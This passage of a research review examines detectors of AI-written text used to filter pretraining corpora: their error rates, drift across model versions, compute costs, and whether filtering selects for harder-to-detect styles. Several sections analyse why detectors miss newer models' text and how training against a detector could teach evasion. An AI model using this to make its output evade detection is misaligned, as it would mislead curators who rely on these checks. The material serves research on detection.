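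In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found near-zero error rates for Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. A curator therefore can't assume that another detector will be nearly as accurate as Pangram.

### Setting the threshold

Jabarian and Imas tested each detector at two kinds of threshold. One maximises the catch rate minus the false-flag rate. The other depends on which errors the user is more willing to accept. A corpus curator has reason to prefer the second, because the first weights the two rates equally, regardless of how much synthetic text the corpus contains or how scarce human text is.

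With Open Pangram, the threshold also determines how much editing counts as machine writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) treats scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited, and higher scores as machine-written. Bestvater and colleagues flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more, so their count includes edited pages. A curator who wants to delete only fully machine-written pages would choose a threshold nearer 0.63.

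Error rates alone cannot show which cutoff produces the best model. To choose the cutoff for FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face trained a small model on the text kept at each candidate cutoff. Cutoffs above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly worsened them on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and PIQA. The same procedure would work for a detector, although benchmarks may not reveal a loss of variety.

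### Pages that a person and a model wrote together

Many pages mix human and AI writing. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of writing requests were from users who wanted the chatbot to change their own text. Sometimes a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next. But when a model rephrases a whole page, the ideas may be the person's and every sentence partly the model's, so there is no boundary for a detector to find.

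Open Pangram flags far more of such pages than Binoculars does. Visokay and colleagues tested both detectors on 258 texts that people had written with current models, which typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of these texts and Binoculars 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts in which a model had written over three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written under a quarter of the words.

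Heavier editing is easier to detect. *SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a detector for mathematical writing, also tests Open Pangram on human texts that models had polished. Open Pangram flagged 13% of those with minor polishing and 65% of those with major polishing. Binoculars flagged 6% and 18%.

A filter can remove a page even if a model has only lightly edited it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram's commercial detector flagged none of the original 2013–15 abstracts, but flagged 64% of them after a model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited versions. A filter using either detector would have deleted the flagged abstracts for their wording, even though the findings were still the scientists' own.

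Whether removing AI-edited abstracts is a mistake depends on why the curator is filtering. A curator who wants new facts and ideas from people should keep them, but one who worries that training text is losing its stylistic variety has a reason to drop them, since AI editing also leaves a common style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* finds that "notably" appears 27 times as often in edited text as in human text.

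Commercial detectors often have a separate "mixed" label for pages that combine human and AI text, but a curator who also deletes pages with that label will lose more human text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tests two commercial detectors on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI". Counting "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as well raised GPTZero's false-flag rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when "mixed" labels were counted.

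A filter could instead delete only the machine-edited words or passages. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to locate edited words inside a text. Deleting passages could help with a page that has one machine-written paragraph, but cutting scattered words out of a rephrased page would make it unreadable.

### Short texts and the human writing that filters remove

Any detector has less evidence to use when a text is short. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars catches more machine text as documents get longer, and *SnapJudge* reports that Pangram 4 also depends strongly on length. *SnapJudge*'s own detectors still caught more than 88% of machine-written prose passages under 100 words. But Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, so their error rates don't cover brief product descriptions or forum replies. A curator has to keep short texts unchecked, drop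 them all or accept more errors on them.

Among human texts, a detector that measures predictability is most likely to remove the predictable ones. Binoculars gave the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, and wrongly classified three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried. These texts appear so often in training data that language models can predict nearly every word. Hans and colleagues note that flagging such texts may be undesirable when cleaning training data. A curator can protect well-known works with a list of exceptions, but the same problem could affect legal boilerplate and other standard wording on many more pages.

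Early on, detectors falsely flagged writing by people working in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts how Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After AI helped with the writing, the average fell to 11.6%. A filter built on those detectors would have deleted most of the original essays and kept most of the versions that a model had improved.

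Newer detectors seem to have reduced this bias. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, with or without grammar corrections. Pangram (2026) reports that version 3.3 of its commercial detector produces fewer false flags on non-native English, but slightly more on human text that has gone through Google Translate. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), the model card for Pangram 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's intended use. Translation is still a problem for filtering a web corpus, because site owners often publish machine translations of pages that people wrote.

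### The cost of scoring a corpus

Hugging Face used 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors to run FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier, a small embedding model with a scoring layer on top, over 15 trillion tokens. Open Pangram has about 3 billion parameters, and reading a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so scoring the same text would take about 2 × 3 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²² operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak, that would take around 60,000 GPU-hours. This is ten times as many as the quality classifier took and about as many as Hugging Face used to compare snapshots.

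Visokay and colleagues measured speeds of 30.1 texts a second for Open Pangram and 10.6 for Binoculars, which suggests that filtering would take a similar amount of computing. On hardware like theirs, processing the 9.7 billion documents in Olmo 3's deduplicated pool would take about 90,000 hours with Open Pangram and 250,000 with Binoculars.

Large developers have enough compute to run a detector over a whole training corpus. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token and running one takes about two, so scoring a corpus with a 3-billion-parameter detector takes as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on it. For a developer training a 32-billion-parameter model on the same tokens, the filter adds about 3% to the compute. Licensing may be a bigger obstacle, since Thai and colleagues committed to releasing their models for non-commercial use only, but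 a company could train its own version. The original dataset cost about $530 to generate, and training the largest model took about eight hours on eight GPUs.

The most accurate detectors are harder to use at this scale. Pangram charges by the word for Pangram 4, and the cost kept Visokay and colleagues from running it on their full sample of 5.1 million pages. It would be cheaper to train a small classifier to imitate the detector, but the classifier would be less accurate. Hugging Face trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier to imitate Llama 3's ratings of educational value, and it reached an F1 score of 82% against those ratings. A detector's outputs may be harder to imitate than ratings of educational value.

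### Deleting or down-weighting

A curator can down-weight the documents a detector flags instead of deleting them, so that the model sees them less often. If each flagged document has a weight w between 0 and 1, the filter leaves the same proportions of AI-written and human-written text as one that deletes documents with a catch rate of c(1 − w) and a false-flag rate of f(1 − w).

In the earlier example of 100 documents, a filter with a catch rate of 80% and a false-flag rate of 4% cut the synthetic share from 25% to 6.5%. If flagged documents instead keep a quarter of their weight, the effective catch and false-flag rates are 60% and 3%, and the synthetic share falls only to about 12%. In exchange, the three wrongly flagged human documents still contribute a little to training.

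That trade makes little sense for a detector that is almost never wrong about human text. It makes more sense when false flags concentrate on one kind of writing, because deleting flagged pages could remove most of that kind from the corpus. The weight can also vary with the detector's score, as in the detector-weighted sampling of *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. With Open Pangram, a page that a chatbot had lightly corrected would then lose a little weight, and one it had written from scratch would lose nearly all of it.

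## Whether filters built on older models catch newer ones

A catch rate measures how well a detector performed on text from particular models, and developers keep releasing new models. Most releases barely affect an older detector, but a few suddenly make it almost useless.

### Twenty-three rewrites of the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions each rewrite the same 4,000 abstracts, published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, all released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced the abstract to a list of main points, then expanded the list into a new abstract of up to 250 words.

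The detectors were copies of RoBERTa-base, a small language model with 125 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each copy on about 3,200 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, then tested it on 791 other papers. They set each detector's threshold to give a false-flag rate of 1%.

They compared four ways of maintaining a detector, which differ only in whose rewrites it trains on:

| Scenario | Training text | Catch rate |
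|---|---|---|
| Current version | Rewrites by the version under test | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | Rewrites by that version and the vendor's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | Rewrites by the vendor's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | Rewrites by the vendor's earliest version in the study | From under 1% to 86% for the newest versions |

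The third scenario is the most common in practice, because text from a new model starts to circulate before anybody has retrained a detector on it. Without retraining, the detector worked well on most releases, including Alibaba's Qwen3 (94.7%) and Llama 4 (99.2%), for which Meta changed its architecture. It then failed almost completely on Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's new Muse family. After GPT-5, one update recovered most of the lost performance. A detector whose training text included GPT-5's rewrites caught 85.5% of GPT-5.1's rewrites.

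Age alone does not explain the frozen detectors' failures. The detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any version from GPT-5 onward, but the one trained only on Qwen2.5 (September 2024) still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 (August 2026).

A looser threshold helps only partly. At a false-positive rate of 5%, detectors trained on past versions caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's.

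The failures also appeared in a smaller test with simpler instructions, where the models had to rewrite an abstract "in an academic language" or improve its clarity and coherence, without the intermediate list. Detectors trained on past versions caught 6–8% of GPT-5's rewrites and 7–15% of Muse-Glimmer's. Even up-to-date detectors, trained on the version that wrote the text, did worse under these instructions, with median catch rates of 88% and 76%.

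### Vocabulary distance

To find out why some releases break a detector and others don't, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the models' vocabularies. For each version, they calculated what share of all the words in its rewrites each word made up. They then measured how far apart two versions were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two versions' word shares, and M is their average. KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(w) × log₂(P(w)/M(w)) over all words w, and it grows as P moves away from M. The divergence between the two versions is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). It is 0 if both versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If one version used only "show" and "reveal", in equal amounts, and the other used only "show", their divergence would be about 0.31.

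The researchers also trained a detector on each of the 23 versions and tested it on all of them. For each of the 253 pairs, they averaged the rates at which each version's detector caught the other's text. Detectors tended to catch less when the two vocabularies were further apart, with a rank correlation of −0.85 (−1 would mean that a more distant pair always had a lower catch rate). The correlation was −0.92 for pairs from the same vendor and −0.74 for pairs from different vendors. After they adjusted for the time between the two releases, it was still −0.79.

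GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary was furthest from that of any earlier version by the same vendor. A much simpler detector, which uses only how often words occur in sentences and no neural network, also failed on them. After training on past versions, it caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

A new model's grammar and sentence structure can change along with its vocabulary, so none of this proves that vocabulary causes the failures. In Xia and colleagues' tests, accuracy on unfamiliar models also correlated with differences in verb tense and pronoun use, at about 0.4 at most.

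### A change of style or learned evasion

Detectors trained on newer models miss text from older models about as often as detectors trained on older models miss text from newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on three GPT-5.6 versions from June 2026 and found that they caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among the 104 pairs of same-vendor versions with different release dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs. The detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites in 41.

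OpenAI released that version of GPT-4 in June 2023, so it cannot have been trained to evade detectors that did not exist until 2026. Detectors can therefore fail almost completely without any evasion. A detector learns whatever separates the AI text in its training data from human writing, and another model's text can differ from human writing in other ways.

Detectors trained on the right model version caught practically all of GPT-5's rewrites and 97.4% of Muse-Glimmer's. The newer models therefore still wrote differently from people, but the older detectors relied on the wrong signs to identify their text.

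This evidence doesn't rule out evasion in any particular case. Training a model against a detector might also give it a new style, and detectors that learned this style might then miss older text, so the catch rates would look much the same.

Developers may also post-train a model to remove familiar AI mannerisms, such as stock phrases, for the benefit of its readers. This would weaken an old detector even if nobody had detection in mind. Whether or not that happened, the newer OpenAI models must have picked up habits of their own, because a detector trained on their text catches almost none of GPT-4's. If post-training had only removed habits, GPT-4's text would share the ones that remained, and the detector should catch it too. A direct test of post-training's effect would need the same model with and without that training, and Nakajima and Mizuno had only finished releases.

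Other explanations fit one failure better than the other. GPT-5 was the first OpenAI model in the study to do internal reasoning before answering, but it also differed from its predecessors in other ways, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Muse-Glimmer's rewrites stayed unusually close to the original abstracts. Their average similarity was 0.946, where 1 means identical in meaning, level with Qwen2.5's and higher than any other version's. They also kept an average of 90% of the numbers in an abstract. Lighter rewriting leaves fewer signs of AI writing to detect, which may be why Muse-Glimmer was difficult even for detectors trained on it. But old detectors also missed most of GPT-5's rewrites, which were the least similar to the originals, at 0.899.

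Detectors can also do poorly on text from models released around the same time as the ones they were trained on. Xia and colleagues found this when they trained detectors on text from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and tested them on text from Meta's Llama 3.3, since the two companies released these models about ten weeks apart. But in Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, a detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of Llama 3.3's rewrites.

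### Covering every version at once

A curator who has text from all the models could run a separate detector for each one and delete any page that at least one of them flags. The alternative is to train a single detector on a mixture. Nakajima and Mizuno tried both with all 23 versions:

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Median catch rate | Catch rate for Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
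| 23 detectors, with one threshold for the whole set | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The first method catches almost all AI-written text, but it would also wrongly flag about one human author in eight, because each detector makes some mistakes that the others don't. No journal could accept that rate, but a curator with plenty of text might. If the same rates held on the web, this method would cut a synthetic share of 24% to below 1%, while discarding one human page in eight. Running 23 detectors need not take much compute, since together they have about 2.9 billion parameters, roughly as many as Open Pangram alone.

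The single detector missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites even though it had trained on some of them. When it trained on every available rewrite instead of one per paper, it still missed an average of 38% of Muse-Glimmer's. The miss rate ranged from 11% to 75% depending on which papers were in the training set.

Training a detector on several vendors' models can help it catch a new release. Detectors trained only on Meta's earlier versions caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 22 earlier versions caught 42.5%, and 22 separate detectors caught 82%, though with a false-flag rate above 10%. The same approach did not help with GPT-5. A detector trained on the 11 versions released before it, from all three vendors, caught 26.7% of its rewrites, compared with 26.6% for one trained on OpenAI's alone. Probably no earlier model wrote enough like GPT-5, while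 by August 2026 the training mixture included several recent models that resembled Muse-Glimmer more than Llama did.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram's commercial detector on 400 rewrites by each model. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human-written. The detector flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. The miss rate was not significantly related to a model's release date.

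GPT-5 had defeated detectors built on earlier OpenAI models but was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, so how hard a model is to detect depends on the detector. Pangram may have trained on GPT-5's text. The amount of rewriting could also matter. Open Pangram's scores estimate how much a model has changed a text, and the commercial detector may work similarly. The commercial detector's miss rate was lowest for the model that changed the originals most and highest for the one that changed them least.

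Pangram's miss rate also varied by subject, from 45% of the rewrites in the health sciences to 27% in the social sciences, so a filter like this could leave more machine-written text in some fields than in others. The company retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September 2026, and Nakajima and Mizuno did not test Pangram 4.

Zero-shot detectors failed for a different reason. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of the rewrites, compared with 73% of the machine-written texts in Visokay and colleagues' English benchmark. It did no better on older models, catching 0.1% of the rewrites by GPT-4, the oldest version, and 30.3% of those by Llama 4, which is almost two years newer. Rewritten scientific prose seems hard for Binoculars to detect whichever model wrote it, so drift is not the main problem.

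### Why other studies find more or less drift

Small model updates can also make a detector perform much worse. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 detectors on text from 29 model versions in seven families. One was Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot method that checks whether a text is more probable than the alternatives a language model would have produced. Its AUROC fell from 0.91 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released seven months later. The AUROC of RADAR, a supervised detector, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 on the same two models.

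Other model updates left detection unchanged or improved it. Across three generations of Qwen models, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.83. The size of the change depends on both the detector and the model.

Yu and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 2 that other developers had modified. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.95 on the ordinary chat model but 0.61 on a pruned version, which had most of its parameters removed. RADAR scored slightly higher on the pruned version (0.79) than on the chat model (0.74). Removing parameters does not usually make a model write more like a person, so a drop in a detector's score is weak evidence that text has become more human.

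In *WAVEDETECT*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used EvoBench to compare how stable detectors are across model versions. Binoculars's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.012 across versions of GPT-4o. An old OpenAI detector's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.258 across versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, and its average of 0.31 was worse than guessing.

However, a detector can have a stable AUROC and still be useless as a filter. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, RADAR had an AUROC of 0.898 on Llama 4's rewrites but caught only 17.0% of them at a false-flag rate of 1%. EvoBench reports only the AUROC, so its results may understate how much less text from newer models a curator's filter would catch.

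Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, found no sign that text from newer models is harder to detect. They collected English and Russian texts from 38 models and trained detectors to locate the machine-written passages in texts of mixed authorship. One of their two detectors did better on newer models, by about 0.11 points of F1 a year, and the other showed no significant trend. The researchers warn against attributing the improvement to the models being newer, because the oldest models were small open ones that were rare in the training data, while newer ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were well represented.

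They therefore mostly tested detectors already trained on text from the new models. Such detectors also worked almost perfectly in Nakajima and Mizuno's study, so the two results don't conflict.

Tolstykh and colleagues also ran a stricter test on whole texts. They removed all text by one developer's models from the training data, then tested the detector on one of those models. They did this for Mistral, DeepSeek and Llama, and the catch rate at a 1% false-flag rate never changed by more than 1.3 percentage points. This suggests that a broad training set helps a detector catch text from developers whose models it was not trained on. But the training data still included text by other developers' models from the same period, so the test does not show how well the detector would catch a new generation of models with a different style.

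The benefit of a broad training set has limits. On MAGE, an earlier benchmark with a different mix of models and kinds of text, their best classifier averaged 68% accuracy, while the same type of classifier reaches 96% when trained on MAGE itself.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, did find that newer text was harder to catch. They had 15 general-purpose models write texts on 1,000 prompts. They then asked each of the models whether each text, and each of 1,000 human ones, came from a person or a machine. They grouped the models into three generations:

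| Generation of the model used as detector | Missed: text from 2023–24 models | Missed: text from 2024–25 models | Missed: text from 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

As detectors, the 2026 models missed about twice as much text from their own generation as from earlier ones. But replacing an old detector with a new one made a far bigger difference than switching from new text to old. Models were not consistently better or worse at recognising their own writing than other models' writing, so a developer cannot count on a model to filter out its own text.

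These models had no training on labelled examples from particular versions and relied on general features of machine text, which may be why they had no sudden failure like the one at Muse-Glimmer. The texts were also easier to detect, because they were generated from a prompt instead of rewritten from a human original. The rise from 6% to 13% may mean that the 2026 models leave fewer obvious signs, or that their patterns are still too new for other models to recognize.

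Asking a large model whether each page is AI-written would cost too much for a whole web crawl. A small classifier trained to imitate the large model's answers would, like any other supervised detector, become less accurate as newer models' writing changes.

### Updating a detector

The simplest remedy is to add text from new models and retrain. Yu and colleagues suggest a less demanding rule: include at least the first version of each model family. Adding text from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 raised one detector's AUROC on later GPT-4 versions from about 0.81 to 0.86, but the gain for GPT-4o was only about 0.01. This kind of rule can work within a generation of models, but Nakajima and Mizuno's frozen detectors show that it can fail badly when a new generation begins.

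Other methods avoid retraining from scratch. Nakajima and Mizuno list several, including some that add each new model to an existing detector as another category. Ren and colleagues study test-time adaptation, which adjusts a detector while it is in use. These methods reduce the work each update takes, but someone still has to decide when an update is needed.

Nakajima and Mizuno propose vocabulary distance as an early warning. A detector's maintainers would have each new model rewrite some texts, measure how far its vocabulary is from that of earlier models, and retest the detector if the distance is large. Nobody has yet tried this on models outside the study. Since the method requires a sample of the new model's text, a curator could instead run the detector on that sample and measure the catch rate. The distance is more useful when every test costs money, as with a commercial detector.

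Updating a detector can also make it worse at catching text from older models. A detector retrained only on GPT-5.6 text would miss nearly everything GPT-4 wrote, and plenty of that text is still online. Curators therefore need to keep text from old models in the detector's training set and check the catch rate for each model after every update.

### From abstracts to web pages

AI-written web pages could be easier to filter than these abstracts, because models write many of them from only a short instruction, while a rewritten abstract keeps the content of a human original. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram caught every passage that recent models had written from a plain prompt. But web pages could also be harder to filter. Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors were trained on the same kind of text they were tested on, and a web filter has to handle shop pages, forum posts and many languages.

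The abstracts were all in English and came from one journal. The detectors that collapsed were small RoBERTa models and a word-frequency method, and larger detectors trained on more varied data may hold up better. The study covered models from only three vendors. It excluded Anthropic's Claude models because of the company's requirements for using their output, and it included no Google models.

The exact catch rates are therefore unlikely to carry over to the web. The pattern of long stable periods with occasional sharp drops should, because it appeared with two kinds of trained detector and three rewriting instructions. A detector that worked on last year's models may still work on this year's, but a curator would have to test it to know.

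A sharp drop in a filter's catch rate on one new model also matters less in a web crawl than in a test of that model alone, because a crawl contains text from many models. Suppose 24% of pages are synthetic, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages catches 95% of the pages from familiar models but only 27% of those from a new one. If the new model wrote a fifth of the synthetic pages, the filter would still catch 81% of synthetic pages overall. About 5.6% of the remaining pages would be synthetic, almost four-fifths of them from the new model, compared with 1.6% if the filter caught 95% of the new model's pages too.

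Curators also have more time than journals. An editor has to judge a manuscript when it arrives, with whatever detector exists then. A curator keeps the crawl and can score it again before each training run. By then, text from the models that wrote its pages is usually available to train the filter on. A page that Muse-Glimmer wrote in August 2026 would probably get past a filter from July, but a filter retrained in October could remove it from the same stored crawl. This helps only with future training runs, because removing the page from the crawl doesn't change models that have already trained on it.

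Scoring the crawl again also requires examples of each model's writing to train the filter. Yuan and colleagues could include only two models from their oldest generation, partly because vendors had withdrawn many of the early candidates. After a model is withdrawn, nobody can generate new examples from it, but the pages it wrote remain in every later crawl. A curator who plans to keep filtering should therefore save a sample of each model's writing while the model is still available.

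## Whether filtering makes the next model harder to detect

Unlike drift, selection would be caused by the filter itself, because the only machine-written web pages the next model trains on would be those the detector missed. If the model learns the traits that helped those pages escape detection, each round of filtering will make the next round less effective. How much less effective depends first on how much one round changes the corpus.

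### How one round of filtering changes a corpus

Suppose a corpus contains several types of text. The keep rate of a type is the share of its documents that the filter keeps, which is one minus the share it flags. If type i makes up a share sᵢ of the corpus and has a keep rate kᵢ, its surviving documents amount to sᵢkᵢ of the original corpus. All surviving documents together amount to the average keep rate, k̄ = Σ sⱼkⱼ. The type's new share is therefore:

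sᵢ′ = sᵢ × kᵢ / k̄

A type grows if the filter keeps it more often than the average document, and shrinks if the filter keeps it less often.

Take a corpus that is 76% human text and 24% synthetic, with the synthetic part split evenly between two styles. The detector recognises style A easily and style B poorly:

| Type of text | Share before | Flagged | Left from 100 documents | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
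| Human | 76% | 1% | 75.2 | 88.1% |
| Style A | 12% | 95% | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Style B | 12% | 20% | 9.6 | 11.2% |
| All | 100% | 14.6% | 85.4 | 100% |

Filtering raises style B from half of the synthetic text to 94% of it, but slightly lowers its share of the whole corpus, from 12% to 11.2%, because the filter flags 20% of style B and only 14.6% of all documents. The next model's training data therefore contains a little less of style B than it would have without the filter, and almost none of style A.

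Style B's share of the corpus would grow only if the filter flagged less than about 14% of style B text. If the filter flagged 1% of it, the same as the false-flag rate for human text, the share would rise to 13.5%. If the filter flagged none of it, the share would still reach only 13.7%. Nearly all of that growth comes from the removal of style A text. Style B grows relative to human text only if the filter flags it less often than it flags human text.

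Because no keep rate can exceed 100%, the rule also limits how much any type's share can grow in one round. The limit is a factor of 1/k̄, which in the example is 1.17, or 17% growth. A filter that deletes little text therefore cannot change the mix of the remaining text very much.

Running the same filter again on the same stored pages doesn't help either, because everything left has already passed. A new round of selection needs new text, which means another model, time for people to publish its output, and another crawl.

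### What the next model copies

How much harder the next model is to detect depends on which part of its training corpus it imitates. At one extreme, the model reproduces the whole corpus in proportion, including the human writing. At the other, it writes only in the synthetic styles, in the same proportions as the corpus. The table shows the share of each model's output that the same detector would flag. The middle row is a control with the same residual share of synthetic text, but with the synthetic documents removed at random.

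| Training corpus | Model imitates the whole corpus | Model imitates only the synthetic text |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 14.6% | 57.5% |
| Same residual share, random deletion | 7.7% | 57.5% |
| Filtered with the detector | 3.8% | 24.4% |

For a model that imitates everything, filtering cuts the flagged share by about 11 percentage points. Around 7 of those points come from the larger share of human text and 4 from selection. For a model that imitates only the synthetic text, the drop is much larger and comes entirely from selection. After a second round, the detector would catch 20.3% of that model's output, and the rate would then settle at 20%, the catch rate for pure style B.

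Some evidence supports the first extreme, at least for models without post-training. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024), models pretrained on several sources generated random text without a prompt on any topic. The output reflected the proportions of the sources so well that a classifier could estimate the training mixture from it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studied systems in which a model's outputs become later training data, and its experiments included a language generation task. How much a system amplified an existing bias depended closely on whether its outputs behaved like samples from the training data, and the system was more stable when they did. A model that samples faithfully would pass on style B at roughly the rate in its training data, while one that exaggerates common patterns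 could pass on more.

But people usually ask a model for something specific, such as a product description or an answer to a question, rather than random text. The model then draws most on the pages that resemble the request. If machines wrote many of those pages, the model could end up nearer the second extreme for that kind of writing. DeepSeek, for example, suspected that its base model had learned from answers on the web written by OpenAI's models.

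The effect also depends on what style B would be on the real web. Some of it would be text in languages the detector handles badly. A filter built on Open Pangram, which is much weaker outside English, would shift the surviving synthetic text toward other languages. The next model might then sound more like earlier models when it writes in those languages, but its English would be no harder to detect. Other survivors would be pages a chatbot had only lightly edited. A model can't learn to evade a detector from those pages in any simple way, since they passed the filter largely because a person wrote most of the words.

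Different developers may also use different detectors, and text that passes one filter need not pass another. A curator could therefore keep a second detector that is not used to filter training data. If the filtering detector's catch rate falls on a new model's output but the second detector's does not, selection is a plausible cause. If both fall, drift or a larger share of human text is more likely.

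### What theory predicts over many rounds

The keep-rate rule has the same form as a result in the theory of models that retrain on curated output. In the setup of Ferbach and colleagues, a user sees K samples from a model and picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much the user likes sample x. The next model trains on the picks. When K is very large, the probability of each sample changes as follows:

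pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / E[e^r]

E[e^r] is the average over the current model's samples. Replacing e^r(x) with the keep rate gives the rule for a filter. When K is small, the multiplier stays below K, so a user who picks one of four images can nearly quadruple the share of the kind they prefer in one round. The filter in the example can raise a share by at most 17%.

They prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so curation works fastest when samples differ a lot. For a filter, if the next model reproduces the filtered corpus perfectly, the average keep rate rises from k̄ to exactly k̄ + Var(k)/k̄. In the example, the variance is 0.092 and the keep rate rises from 85.4% to 96.2%, so flagged text falls from 14.6% to 3.8%. The filter then has much less variation to act on, and the next round achieves much less.

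A training loop that uses only curated output converges on the highest-scoring samples that the first model could already produce. Selection can therefore spread the least detectable writing that models already produce, but it cannot create a new way of writing. By contrast, when a model is trained directly against a detector, every successful evasion changes the model's parameters in a way that makes further evasion more likely.

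In principle a language model gives some small probability to almost any text, so "writing that models already produce" includes a great deal. The limit on how fast a style can spread makes this less worrying. A hard-to-detect style that starts at 0.01% of a corpus and grows by 17% a round would take 44 rounds to reach 10%, and growth would slow well before then because the filter would have less and less other synthetic text to delete.

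Human text slows the process further. Ferbach and colleagues also study loops that add real data in every round. The average score still rises above its starting point, but the model's distance from the real data stays bounded. The gain they can guarantee is proportional to s(1 − s)², where s is the synthetic share of the training data. At s = 0.24, the guaranteed gain is about 14% of what they guarantee for one round of purely synthetic training, though the true gain could be larger.

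Real data is not always enough, though. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested loops of this kind on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with attackers doing some of the curation and deliberately choosing misleading samples. Adding real photographs moved the model back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount did not protect it. Pretraining filters don't deliberately choose misleading samples, and the web still holds far more human text than synthetic, so the comparison shows mainly that the proportion of real to synthetic data matters.

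These results assume that the standard for picking samples never changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a standard that does change, because people come to like what they see often. In that model, a loop that trains only on curated output locks in whatever had an early lead, while adding enough outside reference data leads to the same stable outcome from any starting point. A detector that its maker keeps retraining would instead work against whatever becomes common. The more common a hard-to-detect style becomes, the more examples of it the maker can collect, and the sooner an update cuts its keep rate from 80% to 5%. Regular updates should therefore stop any one style from building up over many rounds.

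The theory also assumes that filtering leaves the human text unchanged, but a real filter removes some of it by mistake, which makes the remaining human text slightly less machine-like. This hardly matters at a false-flag rate of 1%. Open Pangram's rate was much higher on pages combining English with another language, and at that rate the filter would noticeably change which human writing the next model learns from.

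### Pretrained models already pass as human

For a model that imitates its whole corpus, detection fell mostly because the corpus contained a larger share of human text. How much further detection can fall depends on how human a pretrained model's writing already looks.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, measured this. A base model is one that has been through pretraining only, and an instruction-tuned model is the same model after post-training has taught it to follow requests. The researchers took the first sentences of 256 human-written passages, had both versions of a model continue each one, and ran two commercial detectors on the continuations alone. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, the average probabilities that a person had written the text were:

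| Detector | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 30.3% |
| Pangram | 98.8% | 17.1% |

They found similar gaps for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and when the opening sentence came from a machine-written passage instead.

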